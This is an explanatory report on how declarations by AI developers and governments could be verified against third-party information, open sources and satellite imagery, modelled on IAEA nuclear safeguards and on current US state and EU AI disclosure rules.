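# Verifying declared AI development by combining declarations, third-party reports and remote imagery

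## What is being verified, and with what kinds of evidence?

Verification means checking a statement or commitment against independent evidence. Governments have relied on it for decades in nuclear matters. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, compares what states report about their nuclear material and facilities with its own inspection results, outside reports and satellite images. Since about 2023, a small group of researchers has been asking whether something similar could work for advanced AI, where outsiders mostly have to trust what companies and governments say about data centres, chips and models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the problem as showing one actor that another is keeping to agreed rules, ideally without either revealing its most important secrets.

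Suppose a developer (a company or public body that trains advanced AI models) tells a verifier that it runs only one data centre, with the computing capacity of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. This is a declaration, a required or voluntary statement by a company or state about its own activities, sites or equipment.

### Correctness and completeness

The developer claims that the data centre exists and is as large as stated, and that nothing it had to declare was left out. The declaration is correct if the first claim is true, and complete if the second is. Both terms come from nuclear verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts an IAEA framework to AI. In the adapted version, a verifier must establish that declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses or hidden data centres.

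Correctness is easier to check than completeness because the verifier knows which plot of land to look at, roughly what a building of the declared capacity should look like and how much electricity it should draw. To check completeness, the verifier has to look for sites whose locations are unknown. Finding a single undeclared building would refute a claim that there are no others, but no number of empty searches can prove it. How much an empty search lowers the probability of a hidden site depends on how likely the search was to find one. If the verifier starts with a probability *p* that a hidden site exists, and the search would find such a site with probability *d*, then after an empty search the probability is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). For example, if *p* is 20%, an empty search lowers it to about 2% when the search finds hidden sites nine times in ten, but only to about 17% when it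 finds them one time in five. The verifier can therefore conclude very little from an empty search until someone has estimated *d*.

For AI, *d* is probably low for anything but large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that data centres of 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. (A site's size in H100-equivalents is the number of H100 chips that would match its performance.) They think that even facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out if the owner is actively hiding them. They also report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had located the facilities that house about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI was only looking for large sites, so a determined search could find more. It had also traced 15.7 million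 chips to the company that owns them, but that does not show where the chips are.

Nuclear inspectors ran into the same difficulty. For two decades the IAEA in practice concentrated on declared material at declared facilities. In 1991 it uncovered a hidden nuclear programme in Iraq, which had a safeguards agreement with the agency, and it then began checking whether states' declarations were complete as well. The IAEA (2022) still promises only "credible assurances" in its *Safeguards Glossary* and concedes that absolute assurance is impossible. Looking for what a state has left out also takes different tools. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), arms-control verifiers use satellites and other remote sensors to find violations away from declared facilities, and the first few US–Soviet treaties relied on these sensors alone.

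Completeness also depends on what the developer had to declare, including whether capacity rented in someone else's building or chips still in a warehouse count. Baker and colleagues set the threshold at thousands of high-end AI chips, and they count chips spread over many locations as one cluster if a single entity controls them. Under a rule like that, a developer with one big hall and thousands more chips scattered across rented rooms could not truthfully say "no other". The IAEA's additional protocol, an agreement that widens what states must report, requires a state with nothing to report under a heading to write "nothing to declare" there. The state then makes an explicit claim that can turn out to be false, rather than leaving the line blank.

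Strong evidence for one of the two claims does not make up for weak evidence for the other. A developer that wants to break the rules will take the route least likely to expose it, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance of detection on that route. Baker and colleagues make this point, with the caveat that small violations on several routes can add up. Excellent monitoring of the declared data centre, for example, does little good if a second, undeclared one would go unnoticed.

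### Three streams of evidence

The IAEA sorts its evidence into three streams by source. The first is the state's declarations and reports. The second is the agency's own inspection findings and checks of the state's nuclear accounts. The third is information from all other sources.

- Third-party information is information about the declarer from someone who is neither the declarer nor the verifier. In IAEA usage it covers what a state, organisation or individual volunteers about another state, such as a record of an export that a government refused to license.
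- Open-source information is whatever anyone can lawfully obtain: news, permits, company filings, scientific papers, trade statistics, commercial satellite pictures.
- Remote imagery means pictures taken from satellites, aircraft or drones, in visible light, infrared or radar.

These categories overlap. The IAEA classifies commercial satellite images as open-source information, but an image from a government's spy satellite would be third-party information if the government passed it to the agency.

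Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for AI equivalents of the agency's tools. For the declarer's stream, she suggests hardware inventories for each data centre and more detail of the kind developers already publish in system cards, which describe a new model's capabilities, risks and tests. For open sources, she proposes a public database of company announcements, research papers, patent filings and shipping records. The verifier's own stream is hard to reproduce. She notes that even the hardware inventories would need a central body with the power to demand them, and no such "IAEA for AI" exists.

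This reverses the balance of the nuclear system. The IAEA gets the great majority of its information from states and its own work, and according to its *Information collection and evaluation*, third parties supply only a very small part. Someone checking an AI developer today has little beyond the developer's statements and outside sources. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. Baker and colleagues class satellite images and open-source information, the evidence that is easiest to get without anyone's permission, as supplements that are less robust than monitoring devices on the chips or interviews with staff.

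Combining sources can make up for part of that weakness, provided the sources are independent. Suppose each of three methods would miss a hidden site half the time. All three would miss it one time in eight if their failures are unrelated, but half the time if they all fail for the same reason. Two satellites will both miss a data centre whose cooling equipment is well disguised, but the electricity company's records might reveal it.

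The same reasoning applies to confirming a declaration. Ten news articles that all rest on one press release amount to one piece of evidence, and it comes from the developer. A building permit is publicly available but only partly independent, because the developer or its contractor probably supplied its figures. Misleading a planning authority is riskier, though, than issuing a loose press release. A verifier therefore has to check where a figure originated as well as where it was published. When sources with separate origins agree, a false declaration is harder to sustain, because the developer would have had to make the utility's records, the permit and the satellite imagery all consistent with it.

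### What AI development looks like from outside

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. In a training run, computers process enormous amounts of data and adjust the weights step by step until the model performs well. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. "Compute" means both the processing capacity of such chips and the amount of it a task uses. A data centre is the building that houses these chips, along with their power supply, cooling and network.

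Running a trained model, called inference, uses its weights to answer requests without changing them. A single copy needs few chips, but serving a large public can occupy thousands, as training can. For verification, the most important technical difference is the traffic between chips. Chips used for training have to keep exchanging updates to the weights, whereas chips used for inference can work in small separate groups. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore suggest using fast links within groups of, say, 128 chips and only a slow connection from each group to the outside. That connection would be enough to pass text in and out but too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a big training run. A verifier would need access to the building to check the cables.

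From outside, what shows is mostly energy. Koopmanschap and Barten put the draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts, or roughly a kilowatt per chip, around the clock. Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat, and the operator has to get rid of it or the chips will overheat. This is why large-scale training needs so much cooling as well as so much power. The traces that reach the outside world are uneven:

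- The building and its cooling equipment are open to the sky. At 10,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling towers look out of place on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. At a tenth of that capacity the equipment resembles what sits on hospitals and supermarkets.
- The power supply appears in the utility's records as a high, flat load that barely changes between day and night. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills have similar loads.
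- The chips themselves are out of sight, but they leave a commercial trail, because so few companies can make them. According to the United Nations, one firm, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced ones.
- Employees and suppliers know things and sometimes talk. Smaller sites have fewer of both.
- The training run leaves almost nothing of its own. The data, the code and the finished weights can all stay inside. A product on sale shows that a model is running somewhere, but reveals nothing about models the developer keeps to itself.

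### Existence, capacity and use

Someone who claims to have "verified" a data centre may have checked whether the site exists as declared, how much computing it can do, or what it is being used for. Evidence that answers one of these questions can leave the others unanswered.

Outside evidence works best for verifying that a declared facility exists. In the example, a satellite image of a finished building at the stated address, with matching cooling equipment, would be strong evidence of this.

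The verifier has to infer computing capacity by estimating the IT power, which is the electricity available to the computers after cooling and other overhead, and dividing it by the power each chip needs. The result depends on the type of chip, since newer ones do more computing per watt, and on whether the halls are full. A half-empty building looks much like a full one in a photograph, but would have a different electricity bill.

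Locating a data centre does not show how it is used, and even a confirmed 10-megawatt load does not show that the site is doing AI work. Baker and colleagues write of a "large leap" from locating a data centre to determining its use, and Scher and Thiergart treat the two as separate goals with separate methods. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) similarly concludes that remote methods can detect large AI infrastructure and unusual energy consumption, but are limited when the violation is in the software or when someone makes a concerted effort to conceal it.

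A declaration can also be incomplete about a site it lists. In states with comprehensive agreements, which cover all their peaceful nuclear activities, the IAEA's aims include detecting undeclared production at declared facilities as well as undeclared activities elsewhere in the state. The AI equivalent of undeclared production would be an undisclosed training run at a declared data centre, and a search for hidden buildings would not detect the run.

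Capacity does set a ceiling on use. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second in the number format common in training, so 10,000 of them can perform at most about 10^19. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed international agreements that would prohibit training runs above a fixed total, with limits from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Even at full theoretical speed, the declared data centre would need about three years to reach 10^27, so confirming its capacity would nearly settle whether it had exceeded the loosest limit. It could pass 10^24 in a little over a day, so confirming its capacity would be of little help in checking compliance with the strictest limit.

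Even the reassuring half of that result assumes the developer has no other chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training could let a developer split one large run across several sites with around 5,000 chips each. If the developer has a few undeclared sites of this size, a ceiling calculated from the declared building alone is too low.

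## How does the IAEA turn declarations, outside reports and imagery into a conclusion about a state?

Safeguards are the measures the IAEA uses to check that states keep nuclear material out of weapons. Each year the agency draws a conclusion about every state that has a safeguards agreement with it and publishes the conclusions in a Safeguards Statement. It bases each conclusion on a state evaluation, in which staff continually review everything the agency knows about that state. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), a paper for the agency's governing board, each of these states has its own evaluation group, drawn from the safeguards department.

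A hypothetical state can illustrate how an evaluation works. It has two nuclear facilities, a power reactor and a plant that makes reactor fuel by mixing imported plutonium with uranium. The state says it has no means of enriching uranium or of reprocessing, which is extracting plutonium from spent fuel. It has both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol.

### What the state reports

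Under the comprehensive agreement, the state first reports all its nuclear material. It then reports what enters and leaves each facility and the result of each periodic stocktaking. It also supplies the design of each facility, so that inspectors know where material could enter, leave or collect. For certain transfers, it gives advance notice.

The additional protocol extends reporting to things that contain no nuclear material. The state must describe every building on its nuclear sites. It must also report research on the nuclear fuel cycle, factories that make certain equipment (centrifuge parts, for example), exports of specialised equipment, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. These declarations commit the state to a detailed account that other evidence can contradict. For example, if an unlisted centrifuge workshop turns up in a trade record, the evaluation group has a specific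 discrepancy to ask about.

The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access", which means short-notice visits to places outside the routine inspection schedule, including any building on a declared site. By mid-2025, 138 states with comprehensive agreements had a protocol in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

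### Acquisition path analysis

Before it decides what to inspect, the evaluation group works out how the state could obtain weapons material if it tried. Each route is an acquisition path, a series of steps that ends with material usable in a bomb. The imaginary state has at least three:

- It could take plutonium from the fuel plant.
- It could take spent fuel from the reactor and extract the plutonium in a hidden reprocessing plant.
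- It could mine or import uranium without declaring it, and enrich it in a hidden plant.

The analysis covers technical capability, and the IAEA insists that it involves no judgement about whether a state intends to follow any of the paths. The group estimates how long each path would take, and the IAEA sorts the estimates into near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) and long term (five years or more). To keep the estimates comparable between states, the IAEA worked with experts from 13 countries and the European Commission to define a model of a hidden facility, with standard times for processing enough material for a weapon.

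The agency puts more inspection effort into paths that are short or involve sensitive material or processes. In the example, the first path would probably rank highest, since the plutonium is already separated and the state needs no hidden reprocessing or enrichment plant. The other two still get some coverage. The agency sets a detection goal for each path, then a target for each step on it, and the group chooses the inspections and other measures that should meet those targets.

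The agency can catch a state by noticing any one step of a path, because the state has to complete them all. Suppose, as an illustration, that inspectors would notice the removal of spent fuel 60% of the time and that the agency would discover the hidden reprocessing plant 25% of the time. If the two chances are independent, the agency would catch the state on this path 1 − (0.4 × 0.75) = 70% of the time. To raise that to 80%, it could improve detection at the reactor from 60% to about 73%, or double its chance of finding the hidden plant from 25% to 50%. Better cameras at a known reactor would probably be cheaper. The IAEA's explanation of the method contains no actual values for its goals or targets.

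Several levels of senior management and a departmental committee review the finished plan before the head of the safeguards department approves it. The agency also consults the state, particularly about what inspectors will do on the ground. By mid-2025 the agency had used a revised version of this procedure for 45 states. In almost all of them the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell, so the revision mainly moved effort around within a state.

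### What inspectors, seals, cameras and samples add

At the reactor, inspectors can count fuel assemblies, which are large and individually identifiable. To avoid recounting everything at each visit, they put seals on containers and leave cameras running. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it can't prevent them from doing so. If the seals and cameras show that nobody has touched the material since the last count, inspectors can still rely on that count. The agency calls this maintaining continuity of knowledge.

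Once the IAEA loses continuity of knowledge about nuclear material, it can no longer rely on its earlier count, however accurate that count was. The agency has had no access to the Iranian facilities hit in the military attacks of June 2025, and its Director General told the board a year later that it had lost continuity of knowledge there. According to the IAEA (2026), it has been unable to verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium since the attacks.

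Inspectors take environmental samples to detect activities the state has not declared. They wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories check the cloths for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium, whose composition can reveal how the material was processed. A particle of highly enriched uranium in a plant where the state has declared only low enrichment needs an explanation, which may be harmless, such as contamination on second-hand equipment. The agency divides the analysis between its own laboratories and a network of qualified ones in member states, and it runs regular comparison exercises to check that they get the same results.

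Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) cites an IAEA video as saying that in 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, took nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals.

### Material balance

The fuel plant is harder to check than the reactor, because it handles plutonium as loose powder that inspectors cannot simply count. Here the agency relies on a material balance, which works like a shop's stock check:

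Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose the plant begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 290 kg in finished fuel and measures 108 kg at the end. Then 100 + 300 − 290 − 108 leaves 2 kg unaccounted for.

A gap of 2 kg can appear without any theft, because powder settles in pipes and filters, and every weighing and laboratory analysis has some error. If the errors in this balance add up to a standard deviation of 1.5 kg, a 2 kg gap is unremarkable. The IAEA wants to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb, which for plutonium is 8 kg. If the agency investigated every gap above 4.5 kg (three standard deviations), it would have a false alarm in about one of every 740 balances where nothing had been taken, and it would detect the removal of 8 kg about 99% of the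 time.

The method works poorly at large plants. A plant with twenty times the throughput and the same percentage error would have a standard deviation of 30 kg, so the same rule would set the alarm at 90 kg. Removing 8 kg would trigger it about 0.3% of the time, hardly more often than false alarms occur. At a plant that size, a yearly balance is nearly useless for detecting a loss of one significant quantity, so the agency has to rely more on seals, cameras and more frequent checks.

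The sum also fails if the figures are false. Someone could take 8 kg and still report a closing stock of 108 kg, and the gap would stay at 2 kg. Inspectors therefore take their own measurements, some with instruments on site and some by sending samples to a laboratory. For each balance, the IAEA checks whether the state's figures are consistent with one another and whether they agree with the agency's measurements. It does this routinely for every plant that handles more than one significant quantity in loose form.

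Until 1991, the agency based most of its conclusions on this kind of calculation. In *IAEA Safeguards*, Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues list the four numbers behind it: the significant quantity, the time within which the agency should detect a loss, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. The agency still relies mainly on this calculation for declared material.

A verifier could account for a stock of AI chips in the same way, and measurement would be easier because chips are separate objects that can be counted. But the verifier could not use the count to detect a prohibited training run, because running one does not change the number of chips.

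### What open sources, imagery and other states add

For hidden facilities, the agency relies more on complementary access and on what its analysts at headquarters can find out. Software now collects much of the open-source material, and an analyst checks each item before it counts as relevant. The agency must also validate third-party information before using it.

According to the IAEA, analysts compare satellite images with what the state has reported, and inspectors use the images to plan visits. In the imaginary state, an analyst might notice a new building on the reactor site that is missing from the latest site description. The image cannot show what is inside, but it gives inspectors a reason to visit the building, which they have the right to do under the protocol.

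Xinhua reports that the IAEA acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025. That is an average of about 15 for each state under safeguards, though the agency presumably looks at some states far more than others. Fifteen images a year would be plenty for following construction at a few known sites but very little for searching a whole country. The IAEA has also been adding radar images and satellites that return to the same place frequently, and its analysts can now pick images directly from a provider's online catalogue.

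### From an inconsistency to a question

The evaluation group checks whether the state's declarations agree with one another and with the agency's own findings, and whether the declarations and findings fit with information from other sources.

Suppose the group has found both the new building and a paper in which chemists at a state research institute describe a method for extracting plutonium from spent fuel. The state has declared no such research. Each finding could have an innocent explanation, since the building might be a store and the chemists might have worked with harmless substitutes for spent fuel. But together they fit the second acquisition path, in which the state extracts plutonium in secret, so the group has good reason to follow them up.

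The agency then asks the state to explain. The state replies that the building stores filters and that the chemists used substitutes. Inspectors take wipe samples at both places, and the laboratories find no plutonium, which resolves the serious concern. Finding plutonium would have contradicted the explanation about substitutes and left the agency with a much harder question to ask. The state has still made a smaller omission, because the protocol covers state-funded research of this kind even when it uses no nuclear material. The state corrects its declaration.

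Real exchanges can begin with equally ambiguous evidence. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan (IAEA, 2026). The images could not show why the vehicles were there, and someone would have to go inside to find out.

If a state refuses to answer, or its answers are not credible, the agency's Director General can report the matter to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The board can find the state in non-compliance and refer it to the United Nations Security Council. Governments make these decisions, and the evaluation group has no vote.

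### The annual conclusion

The IAEA separates its findings, which describe what its evaluation turned up, from the conclusions it infers from them. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, sets the two side by side in a table of the results for 2024. In the most favourable result, the IAEA finds no indication that the state diverted declared material and no indication of undeclared material or activities. From this it concludes that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, which is known as the "broader conclusion".

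If the agency has made the same finding about declared material but is still evaluating whether the state has undeclared activities, it concludes only that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. Unlike the broader conclusion, this weaker one does not cover completeness, in the sense used earlier.

Before drawing either conclusion, the IAEA requires its staff to carry out the necessary safeguards activities, evaluate all the relevant information and deal with every anomaly, question and inconsistency they identify. They must also have found nothing that the agency judges to be a safeguards concern. The agency cannot draw the broader conclusion until it has drawn the one about declared material.

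The latest Safeguards Statement covers 2025, when the agency applied safeguards in 190 states. The EU's statement to the board, *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (2026), gives the figures for states with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, from the Arabic-language news site Sada El-Balad, gives the rest of the breakdown.

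| Group of states | What the IAEA concluded for 2025 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and protocol, evaluation complete | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 |
| Comprehensive agreement and protocol, evaluation continuing | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 63 |
| Comprehensive agreement, no protocol | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 32 |
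| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated exemption for small quantities | No conclusion | 11 |
| Iran | No conclusion on material previously declared at several facilities | 1 |
| Agreements covering specific items only (India, Israel, Pakistan) | The material, facilities and other items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities | 3 |
| Nuclear-weapon states with voluntary agreements | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreement allows | 5 |

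Three more states belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but have not brought into force the agreement it requires, and the agency draws no conclusion about them.

The IAEA draws no conclusion about 11 states, and the reason is legal. These states have little or no nuclear material, and the old text of their exemption suspends both the requirement to submit an initial report and the agency's right to verify anything in the country. The agency used to draw conclusions about such states anyway, but it says it no longer can because its board revised the text so long ago.

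Placing a state among the 63 is not an accusation either. The agency could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine because the war prevents it from verifying some of the material Ukraine declared. The EU notes that the agency found no sign of a proliferation concern there. But an outsider who sees only the category cannot tell whether a state is in it because of a war, a recent protocol or a question its government has been slow to answer.

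For the five nuclear-weapon states, the IAEA's conclusion is very narrow. In 2024 it covered material in just ten selected facilities across all five, according to JAEA. This group includes the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI. The IAEA has judged completeness only in other states, so there is no precedent for doing so in either country.

Once the agency has drawn the broader conclusion about a state, it can check the state's spent fuel less often. Spent fuel is of little use for making a bomb without a reprocessing plant, and the agency is confident that the state has no hidden one. Hibbs and colleagues describe this reasoning as the basic premise of "integrated safeguards", which applied in 71 of the 75 states with the broader conclusion in 2024. But if the agency missed undeclared activities, it would also be watching the declared material less closely.

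Even the broader conclusion rests on a search that found nothing. After the discovery in Iraq, the agency warned in its Statement for 1991 that violations could escape detection, particularly at undeclared sites. It first drew the broader conclusion eight years later, for two states, once the protocol had given it more information and access.

### Can outsiders check the reasoning?

The Safeguards Statement gives the findings and conclusions but not the reasoning that connects them for each state. The agency does not publish a state's acquisition path analysis, detection targets, evaluation or safeguards plan. A reader can learn that a state received the broader conclusion, but not which paths the evaluation group considered, how likely it was to detect activity on each, or how it interpreted evidence that didn't fit.

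Governments could check the IAEA's work more easily when it used fixed criteria. The agency gave member states its criteria for 1991–1995, partly so that they could judge for themselves whether its inspection procedures were credible. A government could ask whether inspectors had done what the criteria required at a given type of facility. An evaluation of a whole state has no such checklist, because it depends on whether different kinds of evidence are consistent with each other. Hibbs and colleagues argue that the credibility of safeguards depends on a clear procedure for reaching impartial and technically sound conclusions, and that the agency has to explain this procedure to states. When the agency described its approach to evaluating whole states in 2013, a number of governments asked for clarification, and part of the debate since then has been about how much discretion the approach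 gives agency staff.

The IAEA replied in 2014 that it uses the same processes for all states with the same type of agreement, and that the groups follow structured methods designed to limit bias, with oversight from elsewhere in the department. It listed six factors it may consider about an individual state, such as the state's technical capabilities and its cooperation with the agency, and described the list as exhaustive. It held six technical meetings with member states while preparing that reply. After acquisition path analysis was later revised, the IAEA consulted 25 members of the board and representatives of other interested states. It now describes the results as "consistent, well documented, and reproducible".

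This method does more to address complaints that the agency's conclusions are arbitrary than complaints that they are secretive. An exhaustive list of factors limits what staff may consider, and standard times for a hidden plant should stop two groups from treating similar states differently. But only someone with the files can reproduce the result, so outsiders have to take the agency's word that it is reproducible.

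The agency has good reasons not to publish the files. They contain confidential information about nuclear facilities, and states might report less candidly if they expected the agency to publish it. Publishing detection targets would also show a potential violator which path the agency watches least. These reasons apply much less to the general method. The agency could publish a sample evaluation of an invented state, with invented evidence and realistic targets, so that outsiders could see how much contradictory evidence it tolerates before it withholds a conclusion.

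## What do AI developers and governments declare now, and what could they declare?

The IAEA's agreements oblige states to make declarations, which it can then test. No treaty in force obliges a government to declare its data centres, AI chips or training runs. Companies disclose some information by choice and some because recent AI laws, which deal with models, require it. Older environmental and planning rules also produce records, but about buildings and machinery.

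### What companies disclose today

Developers began publishing system cards in 2019, and Krawec describes them as widespread among the leading companies. At first each developer decided for itself what to include. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require much of the same information.

The three laws are very similar. They apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and they place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. They must also publish a transparency report with each new model. In New York, a system card that contains the required information counts as the report, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI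 Models*. A developer that already publishes detailed cards may therefore have little to add.

| Disclosure | Who receives it | When | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | The public | With major new models | Nobody routinely, unless a law applies |
| California, SB 53 | The public and the state | In force since January 2026; incidents within 15 days | The state; no independent audit |
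| New York, RAISE Act | The public and a state office | From 1 January 2027: company details every two years, risk summaries every quarter, incidents within 72 hours | The state office; no independent audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The public and a state agency | Company details yearly from 2027; safety framework and yearly audit from 2028 | An independent auditor, from 2028 |
| EU AI Act notification | European Commission | Within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 operations, or of the developer learning that it will | The Commission |
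| EU data-centre energy reports | National authorities and an EU database | Yearly | Varies by country |
| Air, water and building permits | State and local regulators, and usually the public | Before construction or operation | The regulators |

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The statute, which Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* reproduces, requires developers to file their names, addresses, main owners and contacts. This list does not include data centres, chips or electricity, but the statement must also contain "all the information required by the office". The new state office that runs the scheme could perhaps use this wording to ask for a list of data centres without a new law, though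 a developer might well challenge the request.

The penalty for leaving false information in this filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company the rule covers. Misleading statements about safety can cost more. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and notes that the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

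The state will also have a research centre at Binghamton University that tests AI systems and helps to review the companies' frameworks. But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, so it cannot study models that a developer keeps for its own use.

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later. An earlier version, the engrossed bill in Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, would give auditors unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published and any other material they reasonably need. The developer could require auditors to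 read this material on its premises and could restrict note-taking. The developer would then have 30 days to publish the auditor's report, with redactions.

An auditor with access would make this a real check, but a narrow one. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditor confirms whether a company complies with its own standards. A developer could pass the audit without anyone establishing how many chips it has, because its framework need not give the number.

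In September 2026, six technology companies also signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court. So far it is mainly a promise that needs checking, but it could produce useful evidence if the auditors publish their findings.

The European Union comes closer to asking for figures about computing. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission once a general-purpose model has taken more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must also record the computing and energy used in training, and hand over that record on request. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained powers to enforce them, including by demanding documents and testing the model.

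A separate EU rule, under the Energy Efficiency Directive, requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report their location, floor area, energy use and water use each year. That is enough power for about 500 H100s, at roughly a kilowatt per chip, so the rule covers sites far smaller than an analyst could reliably identify in overhead imagery. The EU publishes only aggregate figures from these reports, which makes them less useful to outside verifiers. The directive also exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection.

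Permits are often more useful to outsiders because anyone can read them. In the United States, a company that wants to run large gas turbines or diesel generators generally needs an air permit, and its application lists the machines, their ratings and their expected emissions. Building permits give an address and a floor area. Some sites also need permission to draw or discharge water. However, a permit shows only what the applicant is allowed to install, and the applicant might install less or wait years to install it. The named applicant may also be a landlord or a project company that few people would connect with the developer.

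### What an outsider could test

An analyst can check most of what appears in a permit against outside evidence. Satellite images can confirm the address and the building, and the analyst can often count the turbines and cooling towers in them. The utility has records of electricity use, and the size of the substation gives a rough upper limit on it.

The model disclosures are much harder to test. Anyone can check the simple parts of a transparency report, such as the release date or the languages a model supports, by using the product, but the important part is the result of the safety evaluation. Suppose a developer reports that its model gave useful help with a biological weapon in 2 of 100 trials. To repeat the test, an outsider would need the same questions, scoring method and model version. Developers have good reasons to keep the questions secret, and they often run such tests on a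 version without the safeguards that customers get. If the outsider ran a similar test on the public product and got a different result, the developer could plausibly attribute the difference to the questions, the scoring or the model version.

Outsiders have no way to check risk summaries about models in internal use, because they cannot use the models and the summaries go to the state in confidence.

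A developer's chip count can help test whether a law applies to it. Suppose a company claims it has never trained a model above the American threshold of 10^26 operations. If it has only 1,000 H100s, the claim is easy to believe, because reaching the threshold would take more than three years even at full theoretical speed. A company with 100,000 could reach it in about twelve days at that speed, so the chip count can't show whether its claim is true.

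The declarations that matter most for safety are currently the hardest to test from outside, while the easiest to test come from rules unrelated to AI safety. None of these regimes requires a developer to link the two kinds of declaration. System cards don't have to identify the buildings where a model was trained, or permits the models inside a building. An outsider could therefore confirm every figure in an air permit and learn nothing about whether a safety framework is true. A verifier would need a declaration that links developer, site, chips and use.

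### Voluntary reports and hardware inventories

Krawec looked for AI equivalents of the IAEA's tools to work out what developers could declare. For each of 24 tools, she considered how complex the technology would be, whether governments would have to cooperate, who would want to implement the tool and how soon they could. She discusses three in detail. A public database of open-source information gets the highest rating, because nobody needs permission to build one. The other two depend on what developers will declare voluntarily or can be made to declare.

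The first is modelled on the IAEA's voluntary reporting scheme, which states use to tell the agency things their agreements don't require, such as shipping routes or trade in quantities of material too small to require a report. They can also report more often than they have to. For example, a state with an additional protocol must make formal reports once a year but can send them monthly. In the AI version, developers would publish summaries of their compute use, known cases of misuse, results of red-teaming (tests in which people try to make a model misbehave) and announcements of outside audits.

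Krawec rates this as moderately feasible. It needs no new institution, and developers already publish some things unprompted in system cards. They also have a motive to publish more if they think it will head off stricter laws. But it depends on their willingness to continue. She thinks pressure from researchers and governments for fuller system cards is more likely to work than a consortium of companies that agrees on common disclosures, because a consortium would require the companies to trust one another.

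State laws already require some of the disclosures in this scheme. Developers must now report serious incidents, and the Illinois bill would require large developers to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments. Compute use is the main item in the scheme that state laws leave voluntary, and the one that outside evidence could best test. If a developer published its total capacity each quarter, analysts could compare that figure with its buildings and electricity use. But a voluntary scheme does little to ensure that declarations are complete, because a developer can leave out a site without breaking any rule.

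The hardware inventory would address this by making the report compulsory. Its nuclear counterpart is the physical inventory listing, in which a facility itemises all its nuclear material by type, quantity, form and location. A data centre's inventory would list its AI chips, ordinary processors, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems. Either the developer or the data-centre operator would submit it. Krawec would keep the inventories confidential, as the IAEA does with states' declarations, so that developers would be more willing to take part.

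She rates the inventory's feasibility as low because no international body can compel developers to file it. That seems right for a scheme meant to reassure rival governments, but a single government could get much of the same information sooner. The EU already collects installed IT power for each data centre, and adding the number and type of AI chips would be a modest change to an existing form. Foreign governments would have to take the collecting government's word for what a national inventory showed, but that government would at least have declarations it could check.

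### Declarations under a draft treaty

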